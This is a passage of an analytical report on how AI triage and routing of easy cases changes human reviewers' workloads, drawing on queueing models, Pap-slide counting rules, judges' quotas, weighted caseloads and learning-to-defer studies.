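|---|---|---|---|
| 10, before routing | 10 mixed | 83% | 23 minutes |
| 10 | 3 hard | 60% | 9 minutes |
| 8 | 3.75 hard | 75% | 18 minutes |
| 7 | 4.3 hard | 86% | 36 minutes |
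| 6 | 5 hard | 100% | Grows without limit |
| 3 | 10 hard | 200% | Grows without limit |

If a manager cuts staff by 70% to match the drop in claims, three reviewers remain. Each still receives ten claims an hour, but those ten now take 120 minutes to review. By the end of an eight-hour day, each reviewer will have received 80 claims and closed 40. If the manager instead cuts staff by 30%, roughly matching the drop in work, the wait still rises from 23 minutes to 36. Even with utilisation held at exactly 83%, the wait would rise to 30 minutes, because each claim now takes 12 minutes to review.

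Filtering by itself therefore shortens the wait in this example. The harm comes from how the manager resets targets and staffing afterwards. If all ten reviewers stay, each receives only three claims an hour, a quarter of the old target, and can't close more than that however fast she works. The manager may mistake this for idleness and cut too many jobs.

These waits are rough estimates. They would be shorter if the reviewers shared one queue, and longer if review times for hard claims varied around 12 minutes instead of always being exactly 12.

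### What models of AI triage add

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration have used the same theory to study AI triage, in which software moves suspicious scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) compared 11,252 chest scans from before and after one American hospital introduced such software to find blood clots in the lungs. In working hours, the mean time from scan to first report fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes for patients who had a clot. On nights and weekends it fell only from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a drop within the margin of error.

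Their queueing model had predicted that the software would save about 30 minutes in working hours and 2 minutes at other times. Examinations arrived every 2.2 minutes on average in working hours and every 3.2 minutes otherwise. With the model's average reading time of about 6 minutes, three radiologists would be busy roughly 95% of the time in working hours and 64% otherwise. At 95%, small changes in staffing have large effects on waiting. In the model, adding a fourth radiologist in working hours would have eliminated almost all of the software's savings.

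Triage reorders the queue without removing any work from it, so some patients wait longer while others wait less. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, modelled brain imaging with several AI triage programs and found that they could substantially delay patients with other urgent conditions. Routing easy cases away does reduce the work, so results on triage don't carry over directly, but they support the general point that the same software can help a lot or hardly at all, depending on how busy the reviewers are.

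### When the old target might survive

Hard claims in the benefits office example take six times as long as easy ones, but real differences can be much smaller. The trainee radiologists in the study by Thompson and colleagues took about 12.1 minutes over a chest scan with a clot and 11.4 minutes over one without. If software had removed every scan without a clot, 85% of the total, the mean time per chest scan would have risen by only about 5%. The trainees averaged 6.1 minutes on other kinds of examination, so removing those and leaving only the chest scans would have nearly doubled their mean time per case. These times are estimated from the gaps between completed cases, but they show that the share of cases removed is a poor guide to how much a target should change.

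German breast screening falls between these two results. At the reading times given earlier, radiologists there would read about a quarter fewer mammograms per hour if software removed the ones it tags as normal. Cases that are hard for software may be quick for people, like the sarcastic post that takes ten seconds to read. The old target is still feasible if the remaining cases take no longer on average than the old mix did.

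A target set for a mixed queue might also still work if it was undemanding. For German radiologists, it would have to be about 25% below what they could manage in a mixed queue. For the benefits office, it would have to be five claims an hour, which would have left reviewers idle for 35 minutes of every hour in the mixed queue. Few employers are likely to have set a target that low.

Software could also make hard cases quicker to review, for example by summarising a sixty-page file. To make 12 claims an hour feasible, a summary would have to cut the time per claim from 12 minutes to 5. If it saved 4 minutes of reading but the reviewer spent 2 minutes checking it against the file, she could close 6 claims an hour instead of 5. In the earlier study of chest X-rays, seeing the software's findings saved radiologists time on normal films but not on abnormal ones, so an employer should measure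 the saving on hard cases before building it into a target. The FDA's queueing models don't include any such saving, because they use the same reading times with and without AI.

### How American laboratories count slides that software has screened

Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have faced a version of this problem. Their cytotechnologists examine Pap slides, which hold cells from the cervix, for signs of cancer. In 1987, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on women harmed by abnormalities that laboratories had missed. According to *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices* (Birdsong, 2012), some cytotechnologists had been examining about 200 slides a day or more. Congress passed a law in 1988, and regulations in 1993 set a maximum of 100 slides in 24 hours.

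*Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016) explains that the cap of 100 slides per day came from expert opinion and applies to a working day of at least eight hours, which leaves 4.8 minutes per slide. Each laboratory must also set a personal limit for every cytotechnologist, based on their performance. A cap prevents people from working too fast, whereas a throughput target prevents them from working too slowly, but both set a number of cases per day that depends on what a typical case involves.

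The FDA approved the first imaging device of this kind in 2003 and another in 2008. These devices select the parts of a slide most likely to show a problem. If the cytotechnologist finds nothing wrong in those parts, she reports the slide as negative. If she sees abnormal cells or a problem with the sample, she has to examine the whole slide. Easy slides therefore take less time but stay in the queue, and hard ones take longer than before because she looks at them twice.

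The manufacturers' studies measured how many slides people screened in a day, but not how long each kind of slide took. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, gives the resulting limits as 200 or 170 imaged slides. These limits suit a day with the same mix of slides as in the studies, but the same number could mean far more work on a day with more abnormal slides.

Laboratories were also counting slides in different ways, so in 2010 the FDA issued a common rule. A slide on which the cytotechnologist checks only the selected fields counts as half a slide. A slide that goes straight to full manual review counts as one, and a slide that gets both counts as one and a half. Gagnon (2012) gives the rule as a formula:

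1.5 × (slides with both) + 0.5 × (fields of view only) + 1 × (full review only) ≤ 100

With these weights, the number of slides a person may examine falls automatically as more of them turn out to need full review.

| Share of imaged slides that need full review | Most slides allowed in a day |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| 20% | 142 |
| 50% | 100 |
| All | 66 |

The last row is equivalent to a queue of only hard cases. If a laboratory applied the imaging limit of 200 to such a queue, a cytotechnologist could examine three times as many slides as the weighted rule allows.

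The weights assume that the selected fields take 2.4 minutes and that a slide needing both steps takes 7.2 minutes, so they are only as accurate as those times. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later timed 102 cytotechnologists, the median time for a full manual review roughly matched the cap of 100, according to Gutierrez. But a cap based on the slower quarter of reviews might have to be lower. He also described a proposal to give each cytotechnologist her own weights, which the imaging system would update from her speed over the previous two to four weeks. Someone who hurried could earn a higher limit, although the proposal mentioned keeping the weights within a fixed range.

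The rules also require laboratories to revisit personal limits. *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), from New York's Wadsworth Center, sets out the state's standards alongside proposed revisions. The standards require a new assessment at least every six months, and every three months during a person's first year with a semi-automated device. A laboratory that changes a limit must record why.

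These rules are the closest precedent for a hard-case queue, because regulators changed how they counted work after a machine changed what the work involved. They do not show whether the weighted count reduced missed cancers. Gill argued that nearly any lower limit would be an improvement, but that adjusting the numbers was not enough.

### Quotas for immigration and disability judges

American immigration judges, who decide whether the government may deport people, had a simpler target that counted an uncontested case as much as an asylum claim with days of testimony. They work for the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), part of the Justice Department. Under a plan that took effect in October 2018, EOIR rated a judge satisfactory only if she completed 700 cases a year, and unsatisfactory if she completed fewer than 560. She also had to meet several deadlines and have fewer than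 15% of her decisions sent back by higher courts.

Managers had some discretion. McHenry (2018) announced the plan in an email, *Immigration Judge Performance Metrics*, and told judges to read the plan together with their union contract. *Article 22* of that contract requires the agency to consider leave, missing interpreters, changes in the law that make cases take much longer, and other factors outside the judge's control. A difficult caseload might be one of these other factors, but the list does not mention it.

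EOIR ended the individual quotas in October 2021. In the September memo *Case Priorities and Immigration Court Performance Measures*, Owen (2025) set targets for whole courts instead and said the agency was not bringing back individual ones "at the present time". Courts should complete 95% of cases within 60 days if the person is in detention and within a year if not, with exceptions for cases that have to wait on another agency or a legal deadline. These targets don't weight cases by difficulty either, although a court can move judges' time between easy and hard cases more easily than a single judge can move their own.

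Owen argues that 700 cases was never too many, since judges completed an average of about 958 each in the 2024 fiscal year without a quota. EOIR reports that this output rose by another 31% in 2025. But the average is a poor guide to what a judge with unusually difficult cases can complete, and totals can rise because cases become quicker to close. While the quota was in force, the judges' union, NAIJ, told Congress that over 60% of judges had completed fewer than 700 cases in a year and 19% had completed more than 900. This wide spread could reflect differences in effort, but a count that ignores difficulty would also produce it if some judges had much harder caseloads than others.

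The Social Security Administration still has a target for its disability judges, who hear appeals from people refused benefits, but managers no longer enforce it. In 2007, the agency asked each judge to issue 500 to 700 decisions or dismissals a year. *Social Security Disability* (2021), a report by GAO, which audits agencies for Congress, found no record of how the agency chose these numbers. Officials said most judges were already reaching 500. GAO calculated that 34% to 43% did so in the three years up to 2007, although it included judges who had worked only part of a year.

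The average case file has since grown to five times its earlier size, but the target has not changed. The agency lowers the target for judges with other duties, but not for longer files. A judge who spends half her time managing an office, for example, has to issue only 250 decisions. Officials at the Department of Labor, whose judges hear cases ranging from black lung claims to whistleblower disputes, told GAO that individual targets would be unrealistic because the cases vary so much.

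Judges could still meet the disability target when files grew longer. The share of full-time judges who met it reached 81% in 2019, after the agency hired almost 700 decision writers and began supervising judges more closely. It fell to 18% in 2020, largely because of the pandemic. GAO did not examine the quality of decisions, so these figures don't show whether judges in 2019 read the longer files as carefully as they had read the shorter ones.

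By August 2024, most judges were below 500 for another reason, a shortage of appeals, according to a GAO update. The agency couldn't schedule enough hearings, so it did not hold them to the target. The judges were in the same position as the ten reviewers who receive three claims an hour and can't close twelve. Officials still considered the target reasonable and had no plans to review it. However, a 2022 union agreement limited how many potentially complex cases, such as those with very large files, a judge can have in one day without her consent.

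No software had removed the easy cases from these judges' dockets, but their quotas show what happens when managers count unlike cases as equal. The effects should matter more once routing has changed the mix of cases.

### How a failing target shows in the records

Reviewers may still appear to meet a target that no longer fits the work. If reviewers in the benefits office close 12 claims an hour after routing, their average handling time is still 5 minutes and a manager will see no change, but they are spending 7 minutes less on each claim than it needs. A drop to five claims an hour would be more reassuring, because it would suggest that reviewers were taking the 12 minutes each claim needs.

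Another possible sign is bunching, in which many people finish just above the target and few just below it. People who are slightly behind hurry to reach the number, and some who are ahead slow down. The union's figures imply that at most about a fifth of immigration judges were between 700 and 900 cases, so there was no large cluster in that range. The median disability judge issued between 421 and 525 decisions a year from 2008 to 2020, close to the target of 500. But the median would also be close to the target if the agency had chosen a number near what judges were already doing. To detect bunching, a manager would need each reviewer's totals from before and after the target was set, or before and after routing began.

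Default decisions may also become more common. If a person misses a hearing, an immigration judge can order their removal without deciding the merits of the case. Such orders are quick to issue and hard to appeal. In *How the Trump Administration's Quota Policy Transformed Immigration Judging*, Blasingame, Boyd and colleagues found that judges issued them in 13.4% of hearings in the year before the quota and 18.3% in the year after. When they compared decisions by the same judge, in the same place, on cases with the same recorded features, the increase shrank to about 1 percentage point, or roughly 5,000 more people ordered removed in a year. Most of the original rise therefore seems to reflect changes in the cases.

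The remaining one-point increase may not be due to lack of time. Blasingame and colleagues interpret it as a response to political pressure, because an administration that wanted more deportations could now threaten judges' careers. The increase was 1.6 points among judges registered as Democrats, with no clear change among Republicans. Time pressure alone should have affected both groups, unless the Republicans were already working fast enough. The share of decided cases that ended in removal also rose, from 30.7% to 38.8%, but those figures aren't adjusted for changes in the cases.

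Disability judges have described the opposite default. When their union sued over the target, its president told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that "the easy way out is to pay the case", since an approval might take only three pages. The union had an interest in saying so, but the claim fits the evidence from patent examiners and parole boards, where the quicker decision was also the one that needed less explanation. A manager should therefore work out which decision takes the least effort in his own office before checking whether it has become more common.

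Reviewers can also keep up their totals by postponing long cases or passing them to colleagues, while the oldest open cases get older. The disability agency tracks this by recording how long each case stays at each stage that a judge controls, and it treats most cases as seriously delinquent after 30 days. The share of delinquent cases fell after 2014, so judges do not seem to have kept up their totals by letting more cases sit. Under EOIR's court targets, by contrast, a case that a judge has shelved without a final decision does not count as complete.

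Unpaid work is harder to see because it makes an unrealistic target look realistic. GAO looked for it among disability judges by tracking the leave and credit hours they earned but gave up. In the benefits office, a target of six hard claims an hour would mean 48 in an eight-hour day. At 12 minutes each, those claims would take 9.6 hours, and a conscientious reviewer might do the extra 1.6 hours at home. At the old target of 12 an hour, the day's claims would take 19.2 hours. No one could make up that difference with unpaid time, so the reviewer would have to hurry, fall back on a default or leave claims undecided.

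## How can targets, breaks and case assignment be set for a hard-case queue?

In the benefits office where software decides the 2-minute claims, a reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each hard claim can close 40 in an eight-hour day. Her employer can try to prevent errors by changing her target, her breaks, the mix of cases, the number of readers or the routing. These measures address different causes of error, and several reduce the number of claims she can close.

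| Measure | Cause it addresses | Hard claims closed per reviewer per day |
|---|---|---|
| Target weighted by difficulty | Time pressure | 40 |
| Four ten-minute breaks | Fatigue | 37 |
| An easy claim after every hard one | Fatigue | 34 |
| A second reader for every claim | Weak evidence and chance errors | 20 |
| An "undecidable" outcome | Weak evidence | Depends on how soon she recognises such claims |
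| Routing by the reviewer's state | Fatigue | 40 or fewer, as the machine takes some back |

### Weighting the target by difficulty

An employer can set a target in minutes of expected work instead of cases. American state courts use this approach, called the weighted-caseload method, to work out how many judges they need. Florida adopted it after a 1997 review found that counting new cases was not enough.

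The National Center for State Courts' *Michigan Trial Courts Judicial Weighted Caseload Study* (2025) describes the steps. For a month in autumn 2024, 97% of Michigan's trial judges recorded how long they spent on each type of case. The researchers scaled these times up to a year and divided them by the number of new cases of each type. The result is the case weight, the average number of minutes a judge spends on a case of that type. The number of judges a court needs is then:

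Judges needed = sum of (new cases × case weight) / minutes each judge has for casework in a year

In Michigan's district courts, a traffic infraction took a judge 1 minute on average and a felony took 52. Traffic infractions made up 49% of new cases but, by these averages, only about 5% of the judges' work. If software handled all the traffic infractions, a manager who counted cases might conclude that the courts needed half as many judges.

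Supervisors can use the same weights to set individual workloads. The Court Manager describes a calculator, developed in a workload study for Yuma, Arizona, that lets the presiding judge even out assignments between judges. In a review queue, a reviewer would get 12 minutes of credit for a 12-minute claim and 30 for a 30-minute claim. This relieves time pressure but does nothing about fatigue or missing evidence.

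Weights are averages, so they suit large numbers of cases better than small ones. GAO judged that the weights federal courts adopted in 1993 were a reasonably accurate measure of the average time a given mix of cases would demand. A reviewer with 40 claims may get an unusually slow set on one day, so a target over several weeks is fairer than a daily one.

A more serious problem is that a time study measures how long people spend on a case, which may be less than they need. If reviewers have been rushing hard claims to meet the old target, their hurried times will become the new standard. Michigan had panels of experienced judges check for this. Judges in business cases said they lacked the time to write opinions, so the panel added an hour to half of those cases, which raised the average from 236 minutes to 266. Judges have an interest in asking for more time, although the panels had to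 justify each change and left several case weights unchanged. A review organisation could get better evidence by measuring how accuracy changes when reviewers have more time.

### Why weights go out of date faster after routing

The National Center for State Courts recommends a full review of case weights every five to seven years, and Florida requires one at least every five. *Florida Judicial Workload Assessment* (Ostrom, Monaghan and colleagues, 2024) lists new technology among the reasons for the state's latest update. Weights can last much longer. The Texas Office of Court Administration's *Weighted Workload Study* (2023) updated a 2007 study.

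An agency can change its machine's confidence threshold in an afternoon, and each change affects how long the average case in the queue takes. Suppose half the housing claims in a queue take 8 minutes and half take 16, so each claim is given the average weight of 12 minutes. The agency then lowers the threshold, and the machine starts to decide all the 8-minute claims. The old weight still implies five claims an hour, but the remaining claims take 16 minutes each, so five take 80 minutes. TRAC's *Civil Cases in District Court*, a guide to federal court data, warns of a similar error, in which weights understate the work of districts that attract the more complex cases of a given type.

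Weights can also become too high. *AI-assisted system improves the work efficiency of cytologists via excluding cytology-negative slides* describes software that classed nearly 70% of Pap slides as negative and helped people read the flagged slides faster. The agency therefore can't assume the remaining cases will take longer.

One solution is to measure a separate weight for each band of machine confidence, such as 0.80 to 0.90. When the threshold moves, the manager only has to drop or add a band. But a new model would score cases differently, so it would require a new time study.

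Another solution is to weight each step of the work. The *2003-2004 District Court Case-Weighting Study* (Krafka and Lombard, 2005) calculated federal weights from how often each event in a case occurs and how long it takes. A benefits reviewer might get 3 minutes for reading the form, 1 for every ten pages of bank statements and 8 for a call to a landlord. These times should change less than the average case does when the threshold moves. The half-slide and whole-slide counts for Pap tests work similarly. The drawback is that reviewers could earn credit by making unnecessary calls.

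### What breaks and daily caps can do

The evidence that breaks improve decisions is mixed. Scottish helpline nurses became more cautious between breaks, but American arraignment judges and Swedish nurses showed no clear change after breaks.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite two studies of radiologists that point towards fatigue. In a workshop with 197 radiologists, readers correctly cleared 82.7% of normal mammograms early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning. The other study covered 117,402 reports by trainees. As the day went on, their drafts differed more from the final versions that senior staff had checked. The difference shrank somewhat around midday, though less so towards the end of the week. Both studies compare hours of the day, so differences between cases or readers could explain some of the change. Mou and colleagues also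 point out that similarity between reports does not directly measure accuracy.

This is enough to justify short, regular breaks as a precaution, but not to promise fewer errors or specify how often to take them. Breaks can also do harm if the target stays the same. With four ten-minute breaks, a reviewer who still has to close 40 hard claims has 11 minutes for each instead of 12. In the earlier diffusion-model example, her error rate would rise from 10% to about 11%, so the breaks would have to prevent more than one error per 100 claims to do any good. Lowering the target to 37 claims avoids this.

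A daily cap limits how many decisions a person makes, but not how fast she makes them. American laboratories therefore also have an hourly limit, which *Informatics applied to cytology* gives as 12.5 Pap slides. With only the daily cap of 100 slides, a person could spend 3 minutes on each and finish in five hours.

The evidence for limiting how fast people work is stronger than the evidence for limiting how many cases they handle. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts* cites research in which people found abnormalities on 10.4% of slides when they had 5 minutes per slide, but on 8.3% when they had 3.7 minutes. The false-negative rate rose from 3.8% to 7.0%. By contrast, the Swedish nurses' ratings hardly differed between the start and end of a shift. A cap or target set for a mixed queue has to come down if the remaining cases take longer.

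### Putting easy cases back

An employer could return some easy cases to the queue to give reviewers a rest. The experiments with volunteers suggest that easy work adds little fatigue, but not that it relieves any. If the reviewer gets a 2-minute claim after each 12-minute one, she closes about 34 hard claims a day instead of 40. She would close just as many hard claims if she paused for those 2 minutes instead, and the pause might well be more restful.

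*Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* makes nearly the opposite claim, that machine screening leaves people less tired because it directs their attention to the parts of a slide that matter. It says they can spend more focused time on challenging cases and laboratories can process more slides. Both benefits depend on the same saved time, so a laboratory that uses all of it to process more slides has none of it left for difficult ones.

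A better reason to return easy cases is to check the machine. In the study of slide-reading software, cytologists disagreed with about 510 (1.7%) of the 29,625 slides that the software had classed as negative. If no person had read the slides, the laboratory would not have known that these results were in doubt. The benefits office could add one randomly chosen machine-decided claim to every nine hard ones, without telling reviewers which it was. At 2 minutes each, these checks would reduce a reviewer's output from 40 hard claims a day to about 39. They would have to earn less credit than hard claims, or reviewers who were behind could use them to catch up.

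### Second readers and an "undecidable" outcome

Some cases stay unclear however long a reviewer looks at them. In the earlier example, a fifth of the reviewer's claims depended on an unrecorded conversation. She got half of those and 10% of the rest wrong, for an overall error rate of 18%.

If two such reviewers judge every claim independently, they will disagree on about 24%. When they agree, they will be wrong only about 8% of the time. Claims that depend on an unrecorded conversation make up 41% of the disagreements, twice their share of the queue. A second reading therefore helps to find cases that may be undecidable.

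A second reading alone, however, doesn't improve the final decisions. If the office settles disagreements by tossing a coin, the overall error rate is 18% again, and each claim takes twice as much reviewer time. A single reviewer with 24 minutes per claim would get about 12% wrong. A second reader is worth the time only if disagreements lead to something new, such as a phone call, a specialist's opinion or the consensus conference in German breast screening. Real reviewers would also do worse than in this example when the same document misleads them both.

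An "undecidable" outcome lets a reviewer stop work on a case that can't be decided from the file. The organisation then needs a rule for handling such cases. It could ask for the missing document, or decide in favour of whoever should get the benefit of the doubt, as American law does for patent applicants.

Tired or hurried reviewers may start marking cases "undecidable" by default. Requiring them to name the evidence that would settle the case makes this less tempting, and a colleague could re-examine a random sample of these cases. Credit should depend on the work done, so that a reviewer can't get 12 minutes of credit for glancing at a file and giving up.

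### Routing that takes account of the reviewer's state

Most routing systems assume that a person is equally accurate all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, propose a system called FALCON that lets her accuracy change with the number of cases she has decided. They train it on simulated sessions of 100 or 200 images:

1. An image arrives, and the system checks how many images the person has already judged in the session.
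2. Using the image and this count, it chooses whether the machine or the person will decide.
3. If the person decides, the count goes up by one and her accuracy changes. If the machine decides, the count stays the same.
4. The system earns a point for each correct answer. During training, it also pays a penalty if the share of images it sends to the person leaves a set range, such as 55% to 65%.

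Sending an image to the person now can make her less accurate later, so the system can learn to send her only the images where she is most useful.

Her accuracy first improves as she warms up and then declines. If *n* is the number of images she has judged, her accuracy *w* is:

Before the peak: *w* = *w*₀ + (*w*ₚ − *w*₀)(*n*/*n*ₚ)²

After the peak: *w* = *w*ₘ + (*w*ₚ − *w*ₘ) / (1 + exp(*k*(*n* − *n*ₕ)))

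*w*₀ is her starting accuracy, *w*ₚ is her peak, reached after *n*ₚ images, and *w*ₘ is the minimum she approaches. The decline is steepest at *n*ₕ images, and *k* sets how sudden it is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 images, her accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after 10 images, and falls to 85% after 75 images and 72% after 100.

FALCON's advantage depends on how steep the decline is. The table gives average accuracy over all possible splits of work between machine and person, for images of 100 kinds of object. Each system was trained and tested with the same type of reviewer.

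| Simulated reviewer | Best alternative | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| Normal fatigue | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Rapid fatigue, from over 90% to under 50% within 80 images | 67.4% | 72.4% |

These gains depend on how realistic the curves are. Zhang and colleagues took the general shape from psychological research, including a paper on perceived mental workload, and drew the numbers at random from ranges they had chosen. Their one comparison with real reviewers used a 1997 study in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON still beat the alternatives when a simulated reviewer followed this decline. But one study of mammograms doesn't show that benefits officers or moderators follow such a curve, and it doesn't support the steepest curves. If a reviewer's accuracy hardly changes over a shift, the first row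 of the table applies.

The simulation also assumes that every image adds the same amount of fatigue, that errors are equally likely on easy and hard images, and that the person never recovers during a session. It therefore leaves out what matters most in a hard-case queue. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue should depend on the case and plan to add this to the simulation.

The system that Mou and colleagues built learns how a person's accuracy usually changes over a session, without assuming a particular curve, and updates its estimate when it receives feedback on whether her recent decisions were right. It sends her a case when her current chance of being right is at least as high as the machine's.

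The researchers based some simulated reviewers on people who had each labelled 200 small images. Only 18 of the 2,571 people became more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of the session, and half of those 18 had failed the attention checks. The new system raised combined accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points for three people chosen from this group. For chest X-rays, the researchers used the daily pattern from the study of trainees' reports. Realistic changes in accuracy were too small to affect which cases the system should send, so the researchers exaggerated them and described the result as a stress test. These results suggest that ordinary changes in accuracy may seldom justify changing the routing.

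In the main experiment, removing feedback lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, because the system had already learned when each person tended to get worse. A benefits agency that hears about errors months later would also have to rely on such a learned pattern. If reviewers' accuracy fell because harder cases arrived in the afternoon, the system would wrongly treat the drop as a decline in the reviewer and give those cases to the machine.

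### When sending a case to a person helps

Sending cases to a person improves accuracy only if she is right more often than the software on those cases. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, state this as a break-even rule and test it with software that predicts when a river will be too warm for salmon. By itself, the software was right on 92.7% of days. It sent 44% of days to a simulated expert, and its own predictions for those days were 93.05% accurate. Overall accuracy fell to 91.3% with an expert who was right 90% of the time and rose to 93.6% with one who was right 95% of the time.

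Overall accuracy figures can easily mislead a manager, because both the machine's average and a reviewer's average from a mixed queue include easy cases. Yu and colleagues recommend estimating reviewers' accuracy from audited decisions. The audit has to cover the cases the machine sends to people and score the machine's answers on them too.

Under the same rule, fatigue may not change the best routing. If a reviewer's accuracy falls from 90% to 85% during the day but the machine gets only 70% of the same cases right, she should still decide them, though a break or more time might help her.

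The costs of errors and reviews can be added to the comparison. If all errors cost the same, a case should go to a person when:

Machine's chance of error × cost of an error > cost of the review + reviewer's chance of error × cost of an error

Suppose an error costs 100 units, a minute of review costs 0.5, and the machine would get 20% of the hard claims wrong. Leaving a claim to the machine then costs 20 units on average. A 12-minute review with 10% errors costs less, at 16 units (6 for the time and 10 for errors). A 5-minute review with 22% errors costs 24.5, which is worse than no review. An office that keeps the old target of 12 claims an hour allows only 5 minutes for each, so it would spend money on reviews that make its decisions worse. It might still have legal reasons to involve a person, although someone with too little time would be a poor safeguard.

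### A test an organisation could run

An organisation could find out which measures it needs by testing its reviewers on closed cases where later evidence has settled the answer, such as X-rays followed by a biopsy or benefits claims that investigators checked in full. Appeals alone would be a poor source of test cases, because people rarely appeal against a wrong approval. The test cases should be ones on which the machine had low confidence, and staff should change names and dates so that reviewers can't recognise the cases.

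The office would put these cases into the normal queue in random order and prevent reviewers from skipping or postponing any case. It could separate the effects of fatigue from those of the time of day by copying the Swedish helpline's overlapping shifts. Half the reviewers would start at 8am and half at noon, and all would draw from the same pool between 1pm and 4pm. The two groups would swap starting times each week so that every reviewer worked both shifts.

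To measure time pressure, the office would randomly assign each review session an average of 5 or 12 minutes per case. The 5-minute sessions should contain only closed cases, so that no real claimant gets a hurried decision. To test whether removing easy cases from the queue does harm, the office could return them on randomly chosen days and compare errors on the hard test cases between days with and without easy cases, keeping the time per hard case the same.

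If more time reduces errors, the target is too high. If reviewers make more errors late in a shift than colleagues who have just started, breaks or shorter shifts are worth trying. If neither extra time nor the point in the shift makes a difference, reviewers probably need better evidence or an "undecidable" outcome. Several causes may be present at once, so the office should also record how long reviewers take and how often they choose the default. It should write down its predictions before looking at the results.

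The effect of time would be easier to detect than the effect of fatigue. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in errors from 10% to 22% takes about 145 test cases in each group, while detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 690. If one claim in ten is a test case, ten reviewers will together judge about 15 test cases a day during the three-hour overlap. The comparison between shifts would take about four months, or somewhat longer because decisions by the same reviewer tend to be similar. Using more test cases during the overlap would shorten it.

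Reviewers may behave differently if they think they are being tested individually. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use accuracy records to monitor individual employees. An office that wants results that reflect reviewers' usual behavior should keep individual scores from line managers and publish only group averages.
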